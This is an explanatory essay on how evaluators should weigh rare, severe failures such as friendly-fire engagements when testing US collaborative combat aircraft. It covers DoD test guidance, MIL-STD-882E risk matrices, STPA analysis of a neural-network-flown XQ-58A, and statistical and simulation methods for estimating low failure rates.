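# How rare failure cases should weigh in evaluating autonomous military aircraft

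## What is being judged, and why one failure is hard to weigh

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed military aircraft whose onboard software flies it and carries out at least part of its mission without a person steering each move. Before an air force fields one, evaluators must judge whether it is good enough. Most of their evidence comes from missions that go well, but an aircraft with a strong test record may still fail badly in one unusual situation, or in one that an opponent has arranged. The difficult part of the judgement is deciding how much that single failure should count.

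### The aircraft and their human operators

The US Air Force already faces this question because it is buying collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed, semi-autonomous jets built to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. In June 2026 it awarded the first production contracts, to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44A (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). The General Atomics aircraft first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October (AVweb, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*).

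At the time of the contracts, the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). More designs are coming. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) described a third aircraft in October, and Defense Daily's *More Than 20 Companies In The Running For CCA, Increment 2* covers the competition for the programme's next round. Flying with crewed fighters is still at an early stage. Anduril's aircraft has flown alongside F-35s, but the company is still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

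The Air Force ordered these airframes before it chose the software that will operate them. Six companies are in a six-year pool for that work, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are due to compete in the first of two six-month rounds. The service plans to name one primary supplier for the current aircraft by summer 2027, but according to Military Times it may license software from any of the six throughout the six-year period. The Air Force also owns the underlying software architecture, so that it can move programs from one aircraft type to another. If hundreds of aircraft run the same software, one flaw can make all of them fail in the same way (a common-cause failure). A change of supplier or a software update can remove a known flaw, but it can also introduce one that nobody has tested for.

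It is less clear what the aircraft will decide for themselves, because neither Military Times nor AVweb specifies who will authorise the release of a weapon. Both call the aircraft semi-autonomous, a term with a formal meaning in US policy. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats the definitions from the department's standing directive on autonomy in weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If the Air Force is using the word in that sense, a person will still choose the target. Reports of a "fully autonomous flight" are consistent with this, because an aircraft can fly without a pilot's inputs and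 still leave the choice of target to a person.

The human role can also change during a mission. The Department of Defense distinguishes a human in the loop, who must approve or reject what the system recommends, from a human on the loop, who watches and steps in when something goes wrong. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without oversight. One aircraft may work in all three ways, so testers also have to check the transitions between them, including the case where the designers counted on a person to intervene and nobody did. Even when a person is involved, they may approve a mistaken recommendation. In missile defence, the department observes, an operator may have too little time to respond or may trust the system blindly.

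### Two kinds of testing

The US military tests new weapons in two main ways. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system works as designed, often on a closed range where the test team plans and controls everything the aircraft encounters. In operational testing, they check whether it works for its users in realistic combat conditions, with the aircraft taking part in wargames or training exercises alongside human operators and other systems. Operational testing traditionally began after developmental testing had finished, but the Department of Defense now wants the two to overlap and to continue after the system enters service, because its software keeps changing.

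Every test method involves a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. The department says that simulations running faster than real time can examine the software over trillions of scenarios, but only by simplifying the world. Operational tests are the most accurate, but they are slow, expensive and few. The department therefore advises testers to begin with large batches of simulations, find the limits of the software's performance, and reserve the expensive tests for the most informative conditions. If a more realistic test contradicts the simulation, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation's models or assumptions.

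This is sensible advice for finding problems, but it makes them harder to weigh. Tests that engineers choose because they expect to learn a lot from them are not a fair sample of missions, so the failure rate in those tests is not the rate to expect in service. A failure that appears only in simulation may also turn out to be a fault of the simulation.

### Routine performance, rare failures and hostile scenarios

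*Routine mission performance* is the share of missions the aircraft completes under conditions representative of its expected use. The figure's accuracy depends on how well that use was predicted. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which was used against static targets such as buildings until operators worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous aircraft's role may well change in a similar way, and its old test score would then describe missions it no longer flies.

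A *rare failure* is a serious failure that arises in a very small share of missions when nobody is trying to cause it. An *adversarially adapted scenario* is one that an opponent, or a tester acting as one, has shaped to make this particular system fail. The same flaw can cause failures in both situations. The department gives the hypothetical example of a driverless vehicle whose vision software has learned to react to a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape, instead of recognising stop signs. On ordinary roads, the vehicle would occasionally stop unnecessarily when something of that colour came into view. An enemy who knew about the flaw could make the vehicle stop on any road by putting a panel of that colour beside every one.

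A *wrongful engagement* is the release of a weapon against friendly forces, or against people or objects that the law protects. It can happen by chance or because an opponent deliberately caused it. Its severity, meaning how bad the outcome is regardless of how often it occurs, makes it hard to count as one more failed mission.

### What the Pentagon's guidebook offers

The Department of Defense wrote its September 2025 guidebook mainly as non-binding advice for government test teams. It matches 29 methods to 15 challenges, and some of the methods suit failures that ordinary missions would seldom reveal. The department recommends automated outlier search, boundary testing and failure path testing for safety and for test coverage. It recommends adversarial testing for exploitable vulnerabilities, but leaves it off the list for safety. This roughly separates rare failures from adversarially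 adapted scenarios, but a programme that gives the two lists to separate teams may never combine their findings. The methods for tracking failures include real-time monitoring of deployed systems, testing after the service has accepted the aircraft, and what the department calls quantified risks and performance growth curves.

One reason for such searching is that weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and the behaviour of friendly forces can combine into billions or trillions of different situations, and no test programme will fly more than a tiny fraction of them. The Department of Defense also reads a 2023 international declaration on military AI as calling for robust testing of "the most dangerous usages in addition to the most common ones". The Department warns that a system that keeps learning in service may lose its training for rare but important situations if its everyday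 work seldom includes them.

After finding a failure, an evaluator must still decide how much weight to give it against mission success. Several passages of the guidebook are relevant to that question, but none gives a weight. The directive on autonomy in weapons aims to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It therefore covers frequency and severity, but an evaluator still needs a way to weigh both against completed missions.

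The Department of Defense comes closer in a passage on simulation, which describes a way to assign a value to each possible decision about a system. Approval gets a high value when performance is strong and uncertainty is low. If performance is poor or uncertainty is high, the method flags the system for more testing or revision. A single model combines mission risk, operational effectiveness, schedule and the cost of testing. The method only organises the weighing, because the values have to come from the programme's own test plan and performance requirements. It would also be hard to apply to an aircraft that completes nearly all its missions but has one alarming, poorly understood failure, because that aircraft combines strong performance with high uncertainty.

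Another recommended method is the assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe and fit for its purpose. The test team records anything that threatens the claim as a "defeater" and answers it with a counterargument or a mitigation. A wrongful engagement in testing would plainly count as a defeater, so the team would have to address it and could not just average it with the other results. But whether an answer is good enough is a matter of judgement, and the department concedes that overall confidence in an assurance case can be hard to assess.

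In its discussion of ethics, the Department of Defense describes a case in which commanders want an autonomous system for a coming operation. Testers have not tested it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already shown unintended behaviour several times, but deploying it immediately might save lives. The department asks whether anyone can ethically use the system, and says only that the responsible decision may be unclear.

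One argument against fixing a universal number is that clear numerical limits encourage people to aim at them or steer around them, as the department warns in its remarks on how to write policy. A ceiling on wrongful engagements might lead a developer to concentrate on passing the test rather than on building a safer aircraft. But an official who decides without a number still gives the failure some weight, and because that weight is implicit, it is harder for anyone else to check.

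### An invented example

In this invented example, an autonomous combat aircraft, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, flies 300 test missions that represent its expected use. It completes 276 of them, or 92%, with no wrongful engagement. Engineers then run a computer search for conditions in which the software fails, and find one scenario in which the aircraft fires on a friendly aircraft. Crewed aircraft complete 85% of the same missions, with one wrongful engagement per 100,000 missions. The air force plans to use the new aircraft for 10,000 missions.

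| Invented figures | Autonomous aircraft | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 92% (276 of 300) | 85% |
| Expected completions in 10,000 missions | 9,200 | 8,500 |
| Evidence on wrongful engagements | None in 300 missions; one failing scenario from a search | One per 100,000 missions |
| Expected wrongful engagements in 10,000 missions | Unknown | 0.1 |

If the test results hold in service, the autonomous aircraft will complete 700 more missions than crewed aircraft would. The engineers have shown that the software can produce a wrongful engagement, at least in simulation, but not how often the conditions for it would occur, so the risk can't yet be weighed against that gain. Because the engineers were looking for a way to make the aircraft fail, the case counts as an adversarially adapted scenario. It may also be a rare failure, if the same conditions can occur by accident.

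One simple answer is to weight the failure by its frequency. The evaluator estimates how often the scenario will arise, multiplies by 10,000 missions, and compares the result with the 700 extra completions. This treats crewed and autonomous aircraft alike, and it prevents a freak case from outweighing thousands of good missions merely because it is shocking. But the result depends on an estimate that nobody yet has. If the scenario arises once in a million missions, the expected number of wrongful engagements over the planned use is 0.01, a tenth of the crewed figure, but if it arises once in 1,000, the number is 10, a hundred times the crewed figure. A clean record over 300 missions is compatible with either rate.

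This approach is even less reliable against an opponent, who, after discovering the scenario, can stage it when it would do the most damage rather than wait for it to occur by chance. Even with a perfect estimate, the evaluator would have to decide how many completed missions, if any, make up for one attack on a friendly aircraft.

The opposite answer is that one such case disqualifies the aircraft, because every aircraft with the flawed software could repeat the error in the same conditions, whereas a pilot's mistake is usually that pilot's alone. The failure is also evidence about what else the software might do, since there is no reason to assume that the search found the only bad scenario.

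Applied strictly, though, the rule would ground the crewed aircraft too, since they also have wrongful engagements on their record. In this example, rejecting the new aircraft would also lose 700 missions that would otherwise have succeeded. The rule would also give developers seeking approval a reason to test as little as possible, because a long enough search through billions of possible situations will probably find a disastrous one for any complex aircraft.

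## Deciding what counts as a failure and how severe it is

Before an air force can weigh a failure, it has to decide which outcomes it wants to avoid. For an autonomous combat aircraft, these include a failed mission, the loss of the aircraft, an attack on friendly forces or civilians, and an incident that widens a conflict. One can lead to another. If the aircraft turns back from an escort mission, no harm is done unless an enemy appears, in which case the crewed fighter it was meant to protect may be shot down.

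### Agreeing the scoring rules before the test

A test team needs more than a list of losses to score a flight. If the aircraft releases its weapon ten minutes late and damages its landing gear on return, whether it completed the mission depends on how completion is defined. Test programmes usually write such definitions down before the first flight, along with rules on who will classify each event and which events they will discard as invalid. Autonomous behaviour makes the definitions harder to write. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that requirements for such behaviour are often inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

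No test team will let an aircraft fire a live missile at a friendly one, so the team has to choose a recorded event to represent a wrongful engagement, such as a release command issued while the software is tracking a friendly aircraft. If a safety device on the range blocks the command, a rule that counts only physical outcomes will miss the event. The example aircraft's clean record is therefore much stronger evidence of safety if the team counted blocked commands.

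Scoring after the event creates a different problem, because a review board can raise the aircraft's score by excluding failures. The example aircraft failed to complete 24 of its 300 missions. Suppose the board finds that a poor radio link on the range caused 12 of those failures and removes them from the record. The score rises from 92% (276 of 300) to almost 96% (276 of 288), although the aircraft has flown no better. The board may make each exclusion in good faith, but radio links fail in combat too. A board that reviews only the failures will also overlook missions that succeeded because the range made them easy.

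In the same way, a board can avoid counting a grave failure by deciding that the conditions lay outside the operating envelope (the missions, places and conditions for which the air force has approved the aircraft), or that the software did what its designers intended. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, discuss two crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire engine, and one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators had not yet established whether the cause was faulty hardware, a software defect or a deliberate design choice. Engineers need to know the cause to determine what to repair and whether the design involves an unavoidable trade-off. But the pedestrian died whatever the cause, so a sound scoring rule records the outcome first and the cause separately.

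Rules fixed too early can also measure the wrong thing. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that programme offices keep revising their main performance measures with testers and operators, because technical measures may not track performance in operations. A team can revise its rules without biasing the results if it applies each new rule to every mission already flown, including the successes, and reports the old result beside the new one.

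### The US military's scales for severity and probability

US military programmes grade hazards under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). This standard defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and likelihood. A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property or the environment.

The current revision of the standard dates from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). It was made mainly to add protection of civilians. In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Hales (2023) describes a new definition of civilian harm and a new reference to civilian-harm requirements that a programme may have to meet. She lists no changes to the severity and probability tables. The policy behind the revision called for features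 such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. A larger revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, though a successor still needed approval.

Hazards fall into four severity categories. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss from $1 million up to $10 million. Marginal hazards could cause someone to miss work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and Negligible hazards fall below those thresholds. The table combines these categories with the probability levels, whose numerical limits come from an example in a non-binding Department of Defense appendix.

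| Probability of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: from 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: from 1 in a million to below 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
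| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Engineers can eliminate a hazard by redesigning the system, but training, doctrine and warning labels cannot move it to this level. An order telling pilots to stay out of the aircraft's way might therefore make a friendly-fire incident less likely, but the hazard could not be classed as Eliminated.

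The severity scales do not adequately cover two of the losses listed at the start of this section, mission failure and escalation. A mission that fails without hurting anyone or damaging anything is not a mishap, so it appears only in the performance figures. Escalation has no severity category, so a shot that damages one foreign patrol boat and starts a war would be graded on the harm to the boat and its crew. The scales also rate both one death and fifty deaths as Catastrophic. An evaluator who cares about these differences has to record them separately.

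### Three failures in the matrix

The figures added to the example here are also invented. In three of the 300 test missions, the aircraft damages its landing gear, and each repair costs $150,000. Engineers also estimate that it will crash once in 2,000 missions. The aircraft costs $9 million, and crashes are assumed for now to hurt nobody. In the remaining failure, which the computer search found, the aircraft fires on a friendly aircraft.

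| Invented failure | Severity | Probability per mission | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing damage costing $150,000 | Marginal | 1 in 100: Probable | Serious |
| Loss of a $9 million aircraft | Critical | 1 in 2,000: Remote | Medium |
| Firing on a crewed friendly aircraft | Catastrophic | Unknown: 1 in a million would be Remote, 1 in 1,000 Occasional | Serious or High |

The ratings in the second row depend heavily on the aircraft's price. If it cost $11 million, its loss would be Catastrophic and the risk Serious, even though it would crash just as often and in the same way. The loss of an $80 million crewed fighter would be Catastrophic even if the pilot ejected unhurt.

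A good reason to let price count is that air forces buy cheap uncrewed aircraft partly so that they can afford to lose some. A rule that treated each loss like the death of a pilot would defeat that purpose. But the Department of Defense counts facility damage, environmental cleanup and the cost of injuries as well as the aircraft itself, so the total loss when a $9 million aircraft crashes into a hangar can easily exceed the $10 million threshold. If the crash could kill somebody on the ground, the hazard is Catastrophic whatever the aircraft cost.

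Common-cause failures also complicate severity grading. If one software flaw destroyed ten $9 million aircraft in one day, the loss would be $90 million. Because a mishap can be a series of events, an evaluator could reasonably grade the crashes together as one Catastrophic mishap. Grading them separately would produce ten Critical mishaps and hide their shared cause.

The probability level is just as easy to change. It depends on the measure of exposure, which can be the number of missions, flight hours or encounters in which the failure could occur, and the standard allows several choices. The crewed aircraft in the example have one wrongful engagement per 100,000 missions, which is Remote and gives a Serious risk. If each aircraft flies 200 missions in its lifetime, the same rate is about 1 in 500 over an aircraft's lifetime, which is Occasional and gives a High risk.

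Splitting a hazard into parts can have the opposite effect. Suppose friendly-fire failures of all kinds occur in 2 of every 1,000 missions. Counted as one hazard, they are a High risk. If a team splits them into four scenarios, each occurring in 5 of every 10,000 missions, it has four Serious risks and no High one. The Department of Defense requires programmes to document the numerical definitions they use. A comparison between two aircraft is of little use unless both programmes used the same exposure and grouped their hazards the same way.

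### Can a risk matrix rank risks?

The risk analyst Tony Cox is the best-known critic of these tables. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he names an earlier version of the military standard as one reason they spread, and notes that little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He objects on mathematical grounds that wide categories put very different risks in the same cell and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The errors are worst when severe outcomes are rare and mild ones common, and he argues that a matrix can then lead to decisions worse than random choice.

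The example aircraft shows both faults. Over 10,000 missions, landing damage would cost about $15 million (100 repairs at $150,000) and crashes about $45 million (five aircraft at $9 million), but the matrix rates the landing damage Serious and the crashes Medium. The friendly-fire failure shows the effect of wide categories. Its risk is Serious anywhere in the Remote band, so its frequency could vary nearly a thousandfold and it would still have the same rating as the landing gear damage.

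Defenders of the matrix can reply that it is meant for assigning decisions, not for measuring risk. It is supposed to get each hazard to the right person quickly and to stop a programme from deciding alone how to handle a grave one. Under the standard, for instance, a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Rough categories can be good enough for that purpose, and everyone knows them in advance. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which sides with Cox, acknowledges that people value the tables for their simplicity and use them when they have little or no data.

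This is a fair defence of using the matrix to route risks, but officials also use the ratings to decide what to fix first, and on that basis the example programme would spend its money on landing gear. Even the routing can depend on a failure rate that nobody knows, because the friendly-fire failure is rated High at 1 in 1,000 missions and Serious just below that rate.

### Grading software by how much it controls

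The Department of Defense's standard treats software differently. It describes the probability that a single software function will fail as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out using historical data to estimate it. Engineers instead assess how much control the software has and whether anything independent of it could intervene.

There are five categories of software control. Software belongs in the top category if it controls hazardous equipment and no person or device can reliably detect a mistake and intervene in time. The next category, "semi-autonomous", covers software that leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act. US policy on autonomous weapons uses the same word but defines it by who selects the target, so an aircraft could be semi-autonomous in one sense and not in the other.

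The category of control and the severity of the possible mishap together determine how thoroughly the programme must examine the software. If the mishap could be Catastrophic, software in either of the top two categories needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Software can fall into the third category if a person has to complete the command and the design includes redundant, independent protection against each defined hazard. The programme may then skip the code analysis.

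A programme that leaves out required work on the most critical software must record that software's contribution to risk as High. The manager can then pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system, whereas leaving part of the software unexamined does not lower an average taken over test missions.

Another appendix, also non-binding, comes closest to assigning a weight to the failure in the example. It rates a software defect High if the defect can lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap in normal or "credible off-nominal" operations or tests. The rating drops to Serious if one independent interlock or human action could still prevent the mishap, and to Medium if two could. The rating doesn't require an estimate of frequency. Firing on a friendly would therefore be rated High as soon as the engineers confirmed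 the defect, unless a separate device could stop the shot. The programme could still argue that the conditions were not credible, but that would be hard to maintain if an opponent could create them deliberately.

These rules work less well for software that has learned its behaviour from training. Engineers can inspect the code that runs a neural network, but the network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training. Sparrow and colleagues consider it generally impossible to understand complex autonomous software by following its logic line by line. Engineers could finish every required analysis and still know little about how the aircraft will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

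### Searching for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies hazards without using probabilities. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, human and machine, that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they consider four ways it could be dangerous: a controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. They then work out what could cause each of these errors.

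Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, explain the method with the example of an uncrewed aircraft that is low on fuel and trying to land on a carrier. The aircraft is drifting sideways at altitude, so its software infers that the crosswind at the ship is too strong and abandons the landing. The remote operator has a report that the wind on deck is fine, expects the aircraft to land, and so doesn't order it to. By the time the operator understands the problem, there may not be enough fuel for another attempt. No component has broken and the software has followed its rules, so a count of component failures would miss the danger, which comes from an assumption about the wind and from information that the operator and the software did not share.

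In the invented example, the four questions would apply to the command to release a weapon. The aircraft might fire on a friendly, or fire a few seconds late, after a friendly has crossed into the missile's path. It might keep guiding a missile after new information shows the target is friendly. It might also hold its fire while an enemy attacks the crewed fighter beside it. The method lists that last case with the wrongful shots, although a performance score would record it as another failed mission.

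Bowers, a flight test engineer, and Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the method on a real aircraft. In July 2023 the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, under the control of neural networks. The networks had learned to fly in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The aircraft and the networks came from separate programmes. The aircraft's own computer clipped any command outside set limits and switched the network off if the aircraft flew too fast, too slow, too high or too low. The network had its own similar cut-off, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time.

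The team assumed that the network could do anything at any moment, and examined whether these protections would be enough. They found that the command limits checked each input separately, so the network could combine permitted inputs into a dangerous manoeuvre. The limits also ignored earlier commands, so the network could swing the aircraft back and forth more and more violently. The speed and altitude limits that triggered the automatic cut-off were hard to change, so the team could test the cut-off only by flying the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot had no direct sign of what the network was doing, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the network was in control.

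The abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* describes confusion over who was flying as potentially catastrophic. It also mentions that a scripted manoeuvre for handing control safely back to the human pilot created risks of its own. This work took place after the traditional airworthiness and safety assessments but before the flight tests, so those assessments had missed these problems or left them unresolved.

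That is good evidence that the standard reviews were not enough for this aircraft, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods. The team held three sessions totaling eleven days, including training, and another group of experts given the same time might also have found some of the gaps. Bowers and Thomas present STPA as one method among several and recommend using it during design, because by the time they applied it the design was settled and some problems could only be patched.

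STPA also doesn't determine how much weight each failure should get. It can show that a dangerous command is possible, but a programme that finds many such commands still has to decide which to fix and which to accept. Analysts can, however, use STPA to find a grave failure that has never occurred in a test and to specify clearly what would have to prevent it.

Designers often use runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor overrides the autonomous controller when the aircraft approaches a forbidden state. Hobbs and six co-authors (2022) used STPA to work out safety constraints for a neural-network wingman flying in formation, with monitors to prevent collisions and keep it inside a permitted area. Such monitors suit limits on things the aircraft can measure, such as distance, speed and position. A wrongful engagement is harder to block, because the monitor would have to identify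 the target as friendly or civilian. If it relied on the same sensors as the main software, it could misidentify the target in the same way.

### Testing without a crew on board

One of the main purposes of flight-test safety rules is to protect the test pilot's life. CNAS argues that the Department of Defense should broaden those rules for autonomous systems because the risk to human life is different when nobody is on board. It says this would make testing more efficient, but accepts that a failure can still be expensive and disrupt operations.

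For some tests the argument is strong. Over an empty range, the worst likely result of flying the example aircraft to its limits is a $9 million loss. The team might accept that loss to learn how the aircraft fails, which it could never do with a pilot aboard. Looser rules could also have helped with testing the XQ-58A's automatic cut-off, which the team could do only at the aircraft's real limits. More flights near the limits would give evaluators more evidence about rare failures before the aircraft entered service.

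The case is weaker when the aircraft flies near other people. The XQ-58A tests used both civil and restricted airspace, with at least one crewed aircraft flying nearby to observe. Collaborative combat aircraft will routinely fly beside crewed fighters. A collision with an uncrewed aircraft is no less dangerous for people in those fighters or on the ground, and it may be more likely because there is no pilot on board to help prevent it. Sparrow and colleagues point out that testers will have to check explicitly for failures that human training and common sense used to prevent.

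The absence of a crew is hardly any reason to treat a wrongful engagement more leniently. The people at risk are outside the aircraft, so the failure is as severe as it would be if a pilot had fired. A programme could reasonably accept more crashes on an empty range while keeping its rules on weapon release as strict as those for crewed aircraft.

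## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

The risk rating of the friendly-fire failure in the invented example depends on a probability that nobody has estimated. An evaluator can estimate it by counting failures over many representative missions, or by working out how often the dangerous conditions arise and how often the aircraft fails in them. Both methods work only for failures that nobody is trying to cause.

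### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that every mission carries the same chance *p* of a wrongful engagement and that one mission has no effect on the next. The chance that a single mission is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* clean missions in a row is (1 − *p*)^n. If *p* is high, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually rule out any rate at which the record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest rate that survives this test is the 95% upper confidence bound:

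(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the example's 300 clean missions, the bound is 0.99%. For long records, the bound *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean missions in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 missions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
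| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

The crewed aircraft's rate is one wrongful engagement per 100,000 missions. To show from flights alone that the new aircraft is no worse, the air force would need to fly it on about 300,000 missions without a wrongful engagement, thirty times the number it plans to fly.

The bound means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, a test team would see 300 missions without a failure at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. The record also provides little evidence about which of the lower rates is the true one. An aircraft that fails once in 1,000 missions has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure, and one that fails once in a million has an almost 100% chance.

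If one of the 300 missions had ended in a wrongful engagement, the bound would be the rate at which the chance of seeing no failures or one is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 + 300*p*(1 − *p*)^299 = 0.05

The solution is about 1.6%. The failure the engineers found by computer search does not belong in this calculation, because it did not come from a representative mission.

The formula also assumes that the test missions resemble the missions to come. If a team flies all 300 over one desert range in clear weather, it learns little about cloud, coastlines or crowded airspace. Missions flown by different aircraft with identical software count towards the same total, so a hundred aircraft could reach 30,000 missions by flying 300 each. But a software update partway through would split that total between two programs.

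### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Civil aviation requires far lower failure rates than these from its most critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, such a system would run for 10 billion hours before failing. A team could expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure if it tested one copy, or 114 years if it tested 10,000 copies at once.

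They also asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the rate at which a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage of debugging and on fewer than 0.1% at the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the other five programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

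*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the other standard reference for this argument. More recently, Bishop accepted in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but wrote that in practice the bound is not low enough for avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

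Butler and Finelli's argument applies less strictly to the example, because they were concerned with failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour. If a mission lasts two hours, the crewed aircraft's rate is 1 in 200,000 hours, which they would class as moderate reliability. Demonstrating that rate would not take a million years. But a fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly 200 missions in their lifetime would complete only 100,000 missions, a third of the number required, so the air force could not have the evidence before the aircraft enters service and might never have it.

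Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their billion-mission target falls to 1.3 years. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it doesn't qualify. The decision to release a weapon comes up much less often, and a simulator might run it millions of times. But each decision depends on what the sensors have recorded over the preceding minutes, so each test takes longer. Somebody also has to determine whether each decision was right.

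Evaluators can reduce how much testing they need by using what they already know. Suppose that before testing, they think the failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 missions or 1 in a million, with equal probability. After 300 missions without a failure, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 43%. They would need about 2,950 failure-free missions to lower it to 5%. If they had good grounds to start with a 10% probability of the higher rate, they would need about 750.

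Those grounds might include the record of an earlier aircraft with the same software, an inspection of the code, or an independent device that can block a shot. An evaluator who ignored such legitimate evidence would demand more flying than necessary. But the reduction of 2,200 missions in this calculation comes entirely from the starting figure, so a programme that chose 10% out of optimism would reach a conclusion that its flights do not support.

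### Simulating rare failures efficiently

Engineers who work on aircraft collision avoidance have dealt with this problem for decades. Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, so nobody can evaluate a new warning system by waiting for collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers tested ACAS X, a family of systems that detect approaching aircraft and recommend manoeuvres to avoid them.

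The developers first built a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other, using nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The model keeps the links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. A computer can then draw random encounters from it in realistic proportions. The usual measure of failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

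The simplest way to use such a model is to simulate many encounters and count the failures. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, is slow when failures are rare. In the invented example, suppose that the dangerous condition arises in 1 mission in 20,000 and that the aircraft then fires on the friendly 40% of the time. In a million simulated missions, the condition would arise about 50 times and the aircraft would fire about 20 times, so nearly all the computing time would go to missions in which the condition never arises.

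Importance sampling reduces this waste. The engineers make the dangerous condition common, say in half of all simulated missions instead of 1 in 20,000. Because the condition is now 10,000 times too frequent, they count each failure as one ten-thousandth of a failure. If they run 2,000 missions, about 1,000 contain the condition, and the aircraft fires in about 400 of those. The 400 failures count as 0.04 of a failure, and dividing that by 2,000 missions gives a rate of 2 in 100,000, the same answer as before with far fewer runs.

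In a real simulation the weights are less simple, because many variables change at once, and engineers may not know in advance which conditions to make common. With the cross-entropy method, they run a batch of simulations, adjust the sampling towards the conditions that came closest to failure, and repeat. They may concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another, which would make the estimate too low and might also make it look precise.

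Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It requires a measure of how close each run came to failure. For a wrongful engagement, this could be the gap between the software's confidence that the friendly aircraft is hostile and the confidence at which it would fire. The engineers run 1,000 random missions and keep the 100 with the smallest gap. They make small changes to those 100 to produce 1,000 new missions, all at least as close to failure, then keep the closest 100 of these, and so on.

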